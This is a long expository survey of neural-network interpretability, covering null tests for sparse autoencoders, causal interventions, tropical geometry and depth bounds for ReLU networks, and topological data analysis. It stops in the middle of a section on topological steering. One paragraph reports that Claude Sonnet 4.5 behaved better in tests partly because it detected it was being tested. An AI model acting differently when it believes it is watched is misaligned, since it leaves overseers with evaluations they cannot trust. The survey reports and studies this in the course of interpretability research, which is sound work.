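Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave each feature a random direction and let training move it only within a fixed distance. On a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single feature, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones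 0.72.

The restriction still left the autoencoders room to learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in this network's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that moves as far as the rule allows can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

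Completely fixed random directions, however, recognised concepts about as well as trained ones, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. An autoencoder with 73,728 candidate features will probably have one that matches a given concept by luck. An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features behind them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones.

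### Why change the network instead of watching it?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether later layers depend on it, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A, B and the output always equal X, so observation alone can't show whether the network works through A alone, B alone or both. All three explanations also pass a common test, in which researchers switch off everything outside the proposed mechanism and check that the output stays the same. Preferring the simplest explanation can't decide between A alone and B alone, because the two units are interchangeable.

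Suppose X is 0 and we force A to be 1. The output becomes 1, so the explanation that leaves out A is wrong. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the explanation that leaves out B, so only the explanation with both units remains. Large networks have many such backups, and researchers usually don't know in advance which changes will distinguish between the explanations.

Interpretability researchers disagree about what they are looking for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network contains a single correct explanation of its behaviour. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't rule out a single correct explanation, but argues that the evidence for most common questions fits several incompatible ones. If so, researchers should report all of them instead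 of choosing one.

Interventions need null tests too. In one test, researchers replace some of a model's feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A clean edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in from France to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 on such edits, and ones with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Learning the directions raises the score, but most of the score doesn't depend on learning them. The method also learns which features to swap, and choosing well from tens of thousands can probably make up for features that mean little.

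An intervention can also mislead if researchers divide the system into the wrong units. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated an old microprocessor running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only Donkey Kong from working, but those transistors were not specific to Donkey Kong. They did some basic operation that the other two games happened not to need.

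### How long should a method get?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how soon a method should prove useful. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead, it would judge its work by proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for the goal of making advanced AI safe.

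The team's main evidence was its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For a long time, the team compared autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits that nobody knew what a better score meant. The team learned more by testing its prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which they mostly didn't.

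Nanda's team also describes a success at Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0%, partly because the model could detect when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with detecting tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without anything close to a full understanding of the model.

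Leo Gao of OpenAI argued the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares practical methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal mistakes the programmer didn't know to look for. Future AI may also be very different from today's models, and someone who knows why a method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

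Gao also offers evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao acknowledges, because the group trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of explaining an existing one.

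Gao agrees with Nanda's team that researchers need to measure progress, but wants to measure how faithful and complete an explanation is. By the strictest measures, every current technique scores exactly zero. Interpretability researchers therefore have plenty of room to improve, as coding researchers did before 1993. But coding researchers knew that their limit could be approached, whereas Gao concedes that fully understanding a network might be impossible. One commenter thinks it is, because a network contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind.

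Another commenter would judge an approach by whether ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, could produce results. A critic of Nanda's team goes further and argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. This is true, but Newton could test his theory long before anyone used it to launch satellites. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should fall about 1/3,600 as far in one second. An apple falls 4.9 metres in its first second, so the Moon should fall about 1.4 millimetres, which matches its orbit.

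So it can be reasonable to wait decades for a theory to become useful while still expecting it to pass tests now. Null tests are among the easiest to run, since many methods can be tested without retraining and some null models need at most one extra run of the network. Mathematicians have also started to take seriously the problem these tests are meant to detect. IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability*, the announcement of a 2026 workshop at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, warns that untrained models can produce compelling but uninformative explanations.

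AI may also shorten the wait for theory. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. If theorems about neural networks become this easy to produce, Becker-Kahn's worry that proofs are slow matters much less.

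The amount of mathematics around a framework is probably becoming weaker evidence of its value, though nobody has measured this. When a theorem could take a good mathematician a year, 200 theorems about a framework at least meant that many capable people had thought it worth their time. Even then this was weak evidence, as the 60 or so papers on the vortex atom show. Now a framework's supporters may be able to produce 200 correct theorems in a week, whether or not anyone else finds the framework promising. A computer can check that each theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to find out whether trained networks satisfy those assumptions.

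## What has tropical geometry told us about neural networks?

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so we know that the main assumption of tropical geometry holds for them. Researchers have mostly used tropical geometry to study expressivity, the range of functions that a network of a given shape can compute. That work has had one clear success, a complete answer to an old question about how many layers a network needs. It has revealed much less about what any particular network has learned.

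### Tropical arithmetic

Mathematicians write the two tropical operations, maximum in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication, as

a ⊕ b = max(a, b) and a ⊙ b = a + b.

So 3 ⊕ 5 = 5 and 3 ⊙ 5 = 8. The tropical square of x is x + x, or 2x. A tropical polynomial is therefore the maximum of several linear functions. For example, x² ⊕ (1 ⊙ x) ⊕ 0 means max(2x, x + 1, 0).

The graph of such a maximum can only bend upwards, but a ReLU network can also bend downwards. That takes ordinary subtraction, which corresponds to tropical division. In 2018 Liwen Zhang, Gregory Naitzat and Lek-Heng Lim proved that every ReLU network computes a tropical rational function, meaning one tropical polynomial minus another. For instance,

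ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) = max(2x, 1) − (1 + max(x, 0)).

The first maximum bends at x = 0.5 and the second at x = 0, so the network has three linear regions. Its output is 0 when x is below 0, −x when x is between 0 and 0.5, and x − 1 when x is above 0.5.

The general proof is short. If a unit receives P − Q, where P and Q are tropical polynomials, then it outputs

ReLU(P − Q) = max(P, Q) − Q,

which is again a difference of two tropical polynomials. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two, and adding several such differences gives another one, so the property carries through every layer. This makes the theorem more of a translation than a discovery, since people already knew that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Its value depends on what the new language lets them prove.

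### Polytopes and regions

The most useful part of the language is the Newton polytope. To draw it, we plot the slope of each linear function in a tropical polynomial as a point and take the smallest convex shape that contains the points. For max(x, y, 0), the slopes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the polytope is a triangle. Each vertex corresponds to the region where its function is the largest.

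When the linear functions include constants, we raise each slope's point in the polytope to the height of its constant. For example, the slopes in max(2x, x + c, 0) are 2, 1 and 0, so the polytope is a line segment with the middle slope at its centre. If c is 1, the middle point lies above the line joining the other two, and x + 1 is the largest function between −1 and 1. If c is −1, the middle point lies below the line, and x − 1 is never the largest. Chu and Kuo (2025) explain in *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* that the number of linear regions equals the number of vertices that remain visible from above.

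Theorists have long used the number of linear regions as a measure of expressivity. With two inputs, each ReLU unit in a single layer bends the output along a line. The plane starts as one region, and the kth line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so it adds at most k regions. Ten units therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions.

Extra layers can multiply the number of regions. On inputs between 0 and 1, the two-unit network 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which gives two regions. Feeding its output into an identical network gives four, and ten copies in a row give 1,024. A single layer of 20 units gives at most 21. But the construction is fragile. If we halve the output weights of every copy, the peak reaches only 0.5, so the next copy's input never passes the point where its slope changes, and ten copies still give only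 two regions.

In 2019 Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found that typical networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum. They proved that a straight line through the input space of a randomly initialised network crosses, on average, a number of regions proportional to the number of neurons. In a second paper that year, they showed that the total number of regions grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. For a network with two inputs and ten layers of ten units, multiplying the bounds for each layer gives an upper limit of 56¹⁰ regions, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, but a typical network has only thousands. Training hardly changed the count, even when the task was to memorise data.

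Theorists have kept deriving maxima for newer kinds of network. Those results can be correct and still describe networks that training never produces.

### How many layers does a maximum need?

Tropical geometry has been much more useful for a question about depth. A ReLU network can find the larger of two numbers with one hidden layer, because

max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and two more units can pass x₁ along as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁). For four numbers, it can find the larger of each pair in the first layer and compare the winners in the second. Eight numbers take three layers this way, and n numbers take log₂ n, rounded up.

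The maximum matters because every continuous piecewise linear function of d variables is a sum of maxima of d + 1 linear functions, some with minus signs. Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun published this theorem in 2005. So if some number of layers is enough to compute these maxima, it is enough to compute anything a ReLU network can. The question is only about exact computation, since one sufficiently wide layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs.

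One hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. Each unit bends the output by the same amount along an entire line, whereas max(x, y, 0) bends along three rays that stop where they meet. In 2021 Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu, Marco Di Summa and Martin Skutella conjectured that no method needs fewer layers than comparing the numbers in pairs. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) states the conjecture precisely as the claim that k hidden layers of any width cannot compute the maximum of 0 and 2ᵏ other numbers. If this is true, the maximum of five numbers would need three hidden layers.

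In terms of polytopes, the question is how many layers a network needs to build a simplex, the shape that corresponds to the maximum of n numbers. A simplex is a triangle for three numbers and a tetrahedron for four. Adding two functions corresponds to adding their polytopes point by point, and taking their maximum corresponds to wrapping both polytopes in the smallest convex shape that contains them. The first hidden layer can make line segments and sums of segments, such as parallelograms, and each later layer allows another round of wrapping. Because weights can be negative, polytopes can also be subtracted.

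In 2023 Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved the conjecture for networks whose weights are all integers. The simplest case of their argument shows that one hidden layer can't compute the maximum of three numbers. With integer weights, all the polytopes have corners at whole-number points, so we can measure area in units of the smallest triangle with such corners. Parallelograms have even areas, and so do all sums of segments. The triangle we want has area 1. Adding a sum of segments to it adds only parallelograms, so the total area stays odd. But if one hidden layer were enough, the triangle plus one sum of segments would equal another sum of segments, and an odd area would equal an even one. Haase and colleagues extended this to every depth by using volumes in higher dimensions.

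The argument fails for fractional weights, because doubling the triangle's sides gives it an area of 4, which is even. In 2025 Gennadiy Averkov, Christopher Hojny and Maximilian Merkert proved a weaker bound for weights that are decimal fractions, with log₃ n in place of log₂ n. The same year, Bakaev, Hertrich and colleagues refuted the conjecture by subdividing a simplex to show that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of five numbers.

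Progress was then very fast. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß and colleagues) showed that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of twelve numbers. The paper considered functions of the form max(A, B), where A and B are sums of pairwise maxima, and averaged each function over all orderings of the inputs. After averaging, only inputs in increasing order had to be checked, and for these every pairwise maximum is the later number. This turned the search into a finite set of linear equations, which a computer solved exactly. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) independently proved the result for eight numbers, and still described it as completely open whether some fixed number of layers is enough for any number of inputs.

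*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) shows that two hidden layers can exactly compute any function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute. For each method, the table gives the largest number of inputs whose maximum it can find.

| Hidden layers | Pairing | Bakaev and colleagues, 2025 | Rueß and colleagues, July 2026 | Brunck and colleagues, October 2026 |
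|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 | any number |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 | any number |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 | any number |

The proof builds the simplex from pyramids whose bases are parallelepipeds (boxes with slanted sides). Two hidden layers can compute the function for such a pyramid, since the first makes the base out of segments and the second adds the apex. Cutting a polytope into pieces adds no depth, because the function for the whole is a signed sum of the functions for the pieces and their overlaps. In one version of the proof, Brunck and colleagues show that a signed sum of pyramids equals n! times the simplex plus parts of lower dimension. Those parts involve maxima of fewer than n numbers, so the same step can be repeated until none remain.

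AI models found several of the key steps, and Claude also translated one version of the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zimmermann and another group published their own proofs at about the same time. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives a formula for the maximum of six numbers that a patient reader can check by hand. It places the numbers around a hexagon and combines the maxima of nearby pairs, using 17 units in the first layer and 41 in the second.

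Deep networks are still useful because two-layer constructions can be enormously wide. For ten numbers, Zimmermann's general formula gives about 1.25 trillion units in the second hidden layer, while pairing takes four layers but only about 30 units in total. Better two-layer constructions may exist, but Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that with any fixed number of layers, the size of the network must grow faster than the number of inputs. With pairing, the size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

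The number of layers needed also depends on which fractions the weights can be. Averkov's bound implies that a network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of ten numbers only if some weight has a denominator divisible by 3. Computers normally store weights as fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, so computing the exact maximum of ten numbers still takes at least three hidden layers in practice. *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* (Cheng, 2026) examines how much division is unavoidable. A network with two hidden layers and integer weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, but not the maximum itself. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple it can compute is either 2 or 6, and nobody knows which.

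### Attention and mixtures of experts

Transformers fit the theory less neatly because attention is smooth. Each position compares a list of numbers called its query, q, with a key kⱼ from every position it has access to. A function called softmax turns the scores q·kⱼ into weights proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/τ), where τ is the temperature. The output is the weighted average of other lists called values.

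Softmax becomes tropical as τ approaches zero, because

τ log(exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ))

approaches max(a, b). With a = 3 and b = 2, it is about 3.31 at τ = 1 and 3.000005 at τ = 0.1. In this limit, attention copies the value from the position with the highest score and ignores the rest. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, show that the possible queries then fall into flat-sided cells, one for each position that can win. They also find how the maximum number of regions grows with the length of the text. With N positions, H attention heads and L layers, it grows as N^(HL), as long as there are fewer heads than coordinates in the residual stream.

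Real models run at a fixed temperature τ, so the weight on the highest-scoring position depends on how far its score is ahead. Su and Liu prove that if it leads every other score by at least δ, the other N − 1 positions together get at most (N − 1)exp(−δ/τ) of the weight. With 1,000 positions and τ = 1, guaranteeing the top position 99% of the weight takes a lead of about 11.5. With a lead of 5, it might get as little as 13%.

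Su and Liu's analysis is mathematical and doesn't establish how close trained models come to this limit. Older measurements suggest that this varies by head. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues found that a few heads in BERT put more than half their weight on the previous token, while others, mostly in the lower layers, typically gave no single token more than about 10%. The tropical picture describes those broad heads poorly. The exact region counts also leave out the rescaling steps between layers, which are not piecewise linear.

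Mixture-of-experts models are a better match. Their router scores a set of small networks, called experts, and sends each token to the k with the highest scores. This choice is tropical without taking a limit, because picking the top k means picking the group of k experts with the largest total score. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, conclude that the maximum number of regions grows with the number of possible groups, which is 28 when the router picks two experts out of eight. They also claim to prove that "shared" experts, which process every token, are necessary to stop the routing from collapsing. This is too strong as practical advice, since Mixtral, a successful model that picks two experts out of eight, has no shared experts.

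### Do regions mean anything?

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, argue that counting a network's regions does not by itself make the network interpretable, so they try to attach a meaning to each region.

They start at the end of the model, where each token j has a list of weights Wⱼ and a constant bⱼ. The model's top prediction for a final activation h is the token with the largest Wⱼ·h + bⱼ. This divides activation space into cells, one for each token that can win. Completing the square shows that picking the largest score is the same as picking the smallest value of

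|h − Wⱼ/2|² − (bⱼ + |Wⱼ|²/4).

This is the squared distance to a centre, minus an amount that differs between tokens. The resulting cells form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells, and a category, such as pets, as a union of several.

Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens interprets an activation from an earlier layer by running it through the remaining layers, with attention to all other positions switched off, and noting which cell it ends up in. In one test, the prompt described a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon had swapped names, then asked which city the Louvre is in. Models usually answered with one of the two irrelevant cities. Applied to layer 20 of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the lens gave the right answer for 56% of the prompts about Paris and 49% of those about Berlin. The older logit lens, which applies the final token scores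 directly to the earlier activation, was right for 5% and 0%. A third method, Patchscopes, was right for 55% and 13%.

These results are promising but uneven. The Geometric Lens was right only 6% of the time on the London prompts with Gemma-2-9B. The choice of layer 20 also came from an earlier experiment in which correct tokens tended to appear around that layer. And it isn't clear how much the geometry contributes, because switching off attention and running the remaining layers doesn't require any knowledge of Laguerre diagrams.

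The evidence for defining concepts as cells is weaker. On Phi-2, a simple classifier using the cells confused animals with plants 11.1% of the time, compared with 12.1% for an earlier definition based on directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the cells did worse, with an error of 10.8% compared with 8.7%. The error rose to about 50% when Ma and Wolfinger shuffled the two categories, so the classifier had found a real difference, but both definitions capture it about equally well. A cell also stands for a next token, but many of the things safety researchers look for, such as an intention to deceive, don't correspond to any one token.

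### Two uses, two verdicts

By the six signs drawn from the older cases, tropical geometry has been useful in the study of expressivity. Its assumptions hold exactly for ReLU networks. The conjecture about depth was falsifiable, and it has been disproved. Theorists were already asking how many layers an exact computation needs before anyone used Newton polytopes to study the question, and no simpler method has given them the bound for integer weights. These results are theorems, so they don't need a null test. The evidence is weakest for lasting use, because the method is young and engineers choose the depth of their networks by experiment. They train networks to approximate functions, so they rarely need to know whether a network can compute a maximum exactly.

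The case for interpretability is much weaker. Most current language models have smooth activation functions and attention that is often far from the tropical limit. Region counts also do badly on the null test, because Hanin and Rolnick found similar numbers in trained and random networks. The Geometric Lens did better than two rival methods on one kind of prompt, but Ma and Wolfinger haven't yet used their cells to change a model's behaviour. They could move an activation just across the border between two cells, then compare the effect with that of an equally large move that stays inside the original cell. If the borders matter to the model's later computation, and not only to its top prediction, crossing one should have a noticeably larger effect. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show whether training contributes to the difference.

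## What has topological data analysis found inside neural networks?

Topological data analysis deals mostly with the shape of a network's activations, whereas tropical geometry deals with its possible inputs. Topologists count two shapes as the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing or gluing. So the outline of a square counts as a circle, but a figure 8 doesn't, because it has two loops.

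The best result from topological data analysis so far comes from rat brains. The method has also found many patterns in artificial neural networks, but simpler statistics often work as well or have not been tried.

### From four points to a barcode

Separate points have no loops, so persistent homology first joins them. We choose a distance, link every pair of points within that distance of each other, and fill in every triangle whose three sides are present. Then we increase the distance and record what changes.

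The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four separate clusters at distances below 1. At 1, the sides appear, joining the corners into one cluster and forming one loop. At √2, about 1.41, the diagonals appear, and triangles fill the loop. The barcode lists the distances at which each cluster and loop begins and ends. It has four bars for clusters, all starting at 0. Three end at 1, and the fourth never ends. The loop has one bar, from 1 to √2.

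Researchers usually interpret long bars as real structure and short ones as sampling noise. For example, 24 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 produce a loop whose bar runs from 0.26 to 1.73. But no fixed length separates long bars from short ones, so a barcode means little without a null model.

The calculation also requires a lot of computing power. A cloud of 250 points has about 2.6 million possible triangles, and finding cavities also requires tetrahedra, of which there are about 159 million. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, 2023) report that the time needed to find loops grows as the sixth power of the number of points, so doubling the points can take 64 times as long. Good software avoids much of this work, but researchers still tend to use only a few hundred points, even when each point has thousands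 of coordinates.

Clusters take much less computation to find than loops, and some researchers compute only clusters. Athreya and Rosen (2025) do this in *HOLE* to find the layer at which an image classifier separates its classes. They argue that a loop would only describe the shape of one class, not whether it is separate from the others. This is reasonable, but as Damrich and colleagues point out, computing only clusters amounts to single-linkage clustering, a method statisticians were already using in the 1960s. Such a study therefore needs to show what the topological vocabulary adds.

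### A torus in the rat brain

A grid cell fires whenever a rat reaches any of many places in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells belong to groups called modules, in which the cells' patterns have the same spacing but are shifted relative to one another. When the rat moves one full spacing in either of two directions along the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its starting activity. A space that repeats in two directions is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Some old video games have the same geometry, since a character who leaves the screen on the right reappears on the left, and one who leaves at the top reappears at the bottom.

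Theorists had proposed that the connections between grid cells allow only certain joint patterns of activity. If so, the activity should stay on the same torus whatever the rat is doing, even sleeping. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues tested this in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), using probes that record many hundreds of cells at once. They studied six modules in three rats, with 65 to 149 grid cells per module, and reduced each module's activity to six dimensions before computing a barcode.

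A torus should give four long bars: one for a single cluster, two for the loops around the tube and around the hole, and one for the cavity inside. Activity in all six modules gave these four bars while the rats explored an open box. To test whether such long bars could arise without coordination between cells, Gardner and colleagues shifted the cells' spikes in time by random amounts, 1,000 times over. The four bars were longer than any from the shuffled data. Simulated networks of the kind the theorists had proposed gave similar barcodes, including the same extra short bars.

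The torus in the open box was not very surprising, because in theory it follows from the repeating patterns that biologists already knew about. Sleep was a harder test, and the torus appeared in five of the six modules during dreaming sleep and in four during deep sleep. In one of the two modules where it was missing in deep sleep, it reappeared when the researchers analysed only the 69 cells that fire in bursts. The other module had just 72 cells, which may have been too few. Rival theories, in which grid cells inherit their pattern from their inputs, can also produce a torus, but they don't predict that it will persist across these conditions.

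Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, found the torus again in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, report that rhythms in the cells' firing play a key role in making the torus appear, so the spatial pattern may not fully explain it.

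### Early work on artificial networks

In 2020 Gregory Naitzat, Andrey Zhitnikov and Lek-Heng Lim trained classifiers on artificial data with known shapes, such as interlocked rings, and counted the clusters, loops and cavities after each layer. The counts fell from layer to layer, and faster with ReLU than with the smooth function tanh. ReLU can merge separate points, whereas tanh never gives two different numbers the same output.

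Some of this simplification was inevitable, because a classifier that gets every answer right has to end by gathering each class in one place, however tangled the classes were at the start. The more interesting claim, that the layers simplify the data steadily along the way, may not hold generally. In 2021 Matthew Wheeler, Jose Bouza and Peter Bubenik used a different summary of the barcodes and found that complexity did not decrease with each layer and often increased during training.

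Other researchers applied topology to the weights. In 2019 Bastian Rieck and colleagues introduced neural persistence, a measure of a layer's complexity. They treated the units on either side of a layer as points and its weights as links, and added the links in order of size, starting with the largest. Each time a link joins two clusters, a bar ends. If w is the size of that link as a fraction of the largest weight, the bar has length 1 − w, and the layer's neural persistence is

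√(Σ(1 − w)²).

For example, a layer with two inputs, two outputs and relative weights of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 needs three links to join its four units. The three largest weights provide these links, so the layer's neural persistence is √(0 + 0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.54. Rieck and colleagues found that neural persistence was higher in networks trained with methods known to improve performance. They also used it to decide when to stop training without setting aside data for checking.

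If all four weights had been the same size, the result would have been zero. The measure therefore depends heavily on how unequal the weights are, which has little to do with shape. In 2023 Leander Girrbach and colleagues showed that neural persistence mainly reflects the variance of the weights and whether the large ones are concentrated on particular units. They found no relevant concentration in the later layers of deep networks, so the measure was roughly equivalent to the variance there. Rieck's group had found something useful, but one line of code could have calculated most of it. Girrbach and colleagues proposed a new version that treats the whole network as one graph and corrects for the variance.

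### How noise hides a circle

Topologists have proved that small movements of the points change a barcode only slightly. This doesn't guarantee that barcodes are robust to noise in data with many coordinates, because a small amount of noise in each coordinate adds up to a large movement.

Damrich and colleagues demonstrated the problem by placing 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. After the noise is added, two points that started in the same place are about 0.25 × √(2 × 50) = 2.5 apart, while two points on opposite sides of the circle, which started 2 apart, are about √(2² + 2.5²) = 3.2 apart. These distances vary randomly by about 0.25 either way, so near and far points become hard to tell apart. At this noise level, the ordinary method stopped finding the loop at about 30 dimensions.

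To get round this, they linked each point only to its 15 or so nearest neighbours, which remain fairly reliable when long distances don't. They then measured how easily a random walk along the links gets from one point to another and back. One such measure is the effective resistance, which treats every link as an electrical resistor. Noise sometimes creates a false link across the middle of the circle, which ruins a measure based on the shortest path but barely changes the resistance, because most routes still go round the edge.

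With these distances, Damrich and colleagues found the circle at noise levels where the ordinary method failed. The distances also did better than the alternatives on six single-cell gene-activity datasets where biologists already knew which cycles to expect. But the method needed more than 1,000 points to work well on a torus, and nobody has proved when it works. The shortest-path distance that Naitzat's group had used brought only a modest improvement, as did distances similar to those of Gardner and colleagues. Gardner's group had first removed much of the noise by reducing their data to six dimensions.

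Suppose we want to know whether a model arranges the months in a circle, and we collect its activations from sentences that mention them. The sentences also differ in topic, length and grammar, and these differences move the points in other directions. When we look for the circle, this variation acts as noise, even though the activations for any one sentence are exactly repeatable. The noise can also spread across far more than 50 dimensions.

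### Four studies of language models

Recent studies of language models have built point clouds from different kinds of data. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the written reasoning of models prompted to reason in a single chain of steps, a tree of alternatives, or a graph whose branches can merge. On school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini got 67% right with chains, 75.5% with trees and 79% with graphs. The average number of loops per problem rose in the same order, from 0.08 to 0.27 to 0.70.

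The points in these clouds came from the text of the written steps, not from the model's activations. A separate program turned each step into a list of numbers, and Li and colleagues then added a code for the step's position, using a different code for each style of reasoning. They chose the code for graphs because it preserves loops, so some of the extra loops probably come from the code. Giving unrelated sentences the same position codes would show how many loops the codes add.

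The loops also predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the time taken. When Li and colleagues considered only the path to the final answer, the relationship reversed, and fewer loops went with higher accuracy. They explained the original link between more loops and higher accuracy as broad exploration, and the reversed one as focused reasoning. Both explanations are plausible, but it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the approach.

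Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) did use activations in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, and their controls are the most thorough of the four studies. They gave four models extra training on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. Every few steps, they recorded the activation at the last token of each of 250 prompts and measured how much the barcode for loops had changed. Most of the change came early. Shuffling the order of the recordings usually removed this early concentration, which was significantly stronger in the real order in 11 of 12 cases.

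Malhotra and colleagues also tracked the cloud's centre, its variance and the mean distance between points. All three showed the same early burst, so detecting it doesn't require topology. The barcode kept changing after these simpler measures had settled, perhaps because it detects a subtler reorganisation, or perhaps because small shifts in a few hundred short bars kept adding up. Moving the points at random by the same amounts would help to decide between these explanations.

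Their other null model gives a reason to worry about the short bars. A random cloud with the same number of points and dimensions had about 238 loops and a persistence entropy of about 5.07, both similar to the trained models' values. Persistence entropy measures how equal the cluster bars are in length. Each calculation used 160 points, which produce 159 cluster bars that end, so the largest possible entropy is the natural logarithm of 159, also about 5.07. The bars in the random cloud were therefore almost equal in length, as expected when all the distances in a high-dimensional cloud are similar. For this reason, Malhotra and colleagues rely on how 41 summaries change together, not on any single number.

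They also claim that helpful and harmless training leave different topological signatures. The evidence is weaker, because it rests mainly on one training run per type of data. When they repeated the early part of training with three random starts for three of the models, the types of training were statistically indistinguishable.

The third study concerns ambiguous questions, which have either no valid answer or more than one. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treated the activations of each question's tokens as a separate cloud and reduced its barcode to seven numbers. A simple classifier used these numbers to tell clear questions from ambiguous ones. Averaged over eight models, it scored 78.6% on a measure that weights both classes equally, compared with 75.5% for a classifier that used seven individual neurons.

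The main comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the seven numbers separate ambiguous questions from clear ones by length. Each ambiguous question is paired with a clear one, and people usually make a question clear by adding words. "Who won the cup?" might become "Who won the men's football World Cup in 2018?" One of the seven numbers is the five longest cluster bars' share of the total bar length. If all the bars were equal, this share would be 50% for a question with 11 tokens and 25% for one with 21, so it partly measures length. The topological scores also hardly differ between models, ranging from 78.0% to 79.3%, while the scores from neurons range from 66.5% to 83.6%. We would expect this if the seven numbers mostly reflected the text. Testing a classifier that only counts tokens would take a few minutes.

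Jiang and colleagues also used the seven numbers to steer models towards admitting that a question is unclear. For each question, they found other questions with similar topology and pushed the activations in the direction that separated good responses from bad ones. This raised the share of acceptable responses to 51%, compared with 27% for the neuron method. But their method could change thousands of coordinates, while the neuron method changed only seven. A fairer test would keep their method but choose the other questions by an ordinary distance measure, or at random.

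*Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) directly compares a topological method for finding steering directions with the usual, simpler one, which subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The topological method uses cluster bars to pick out distinctive groups of harmful prompts and builds the direction from those groups. The paper measures how far apart each direction puts the harmful and harmless activations on new prompts, relative to their overall spread.

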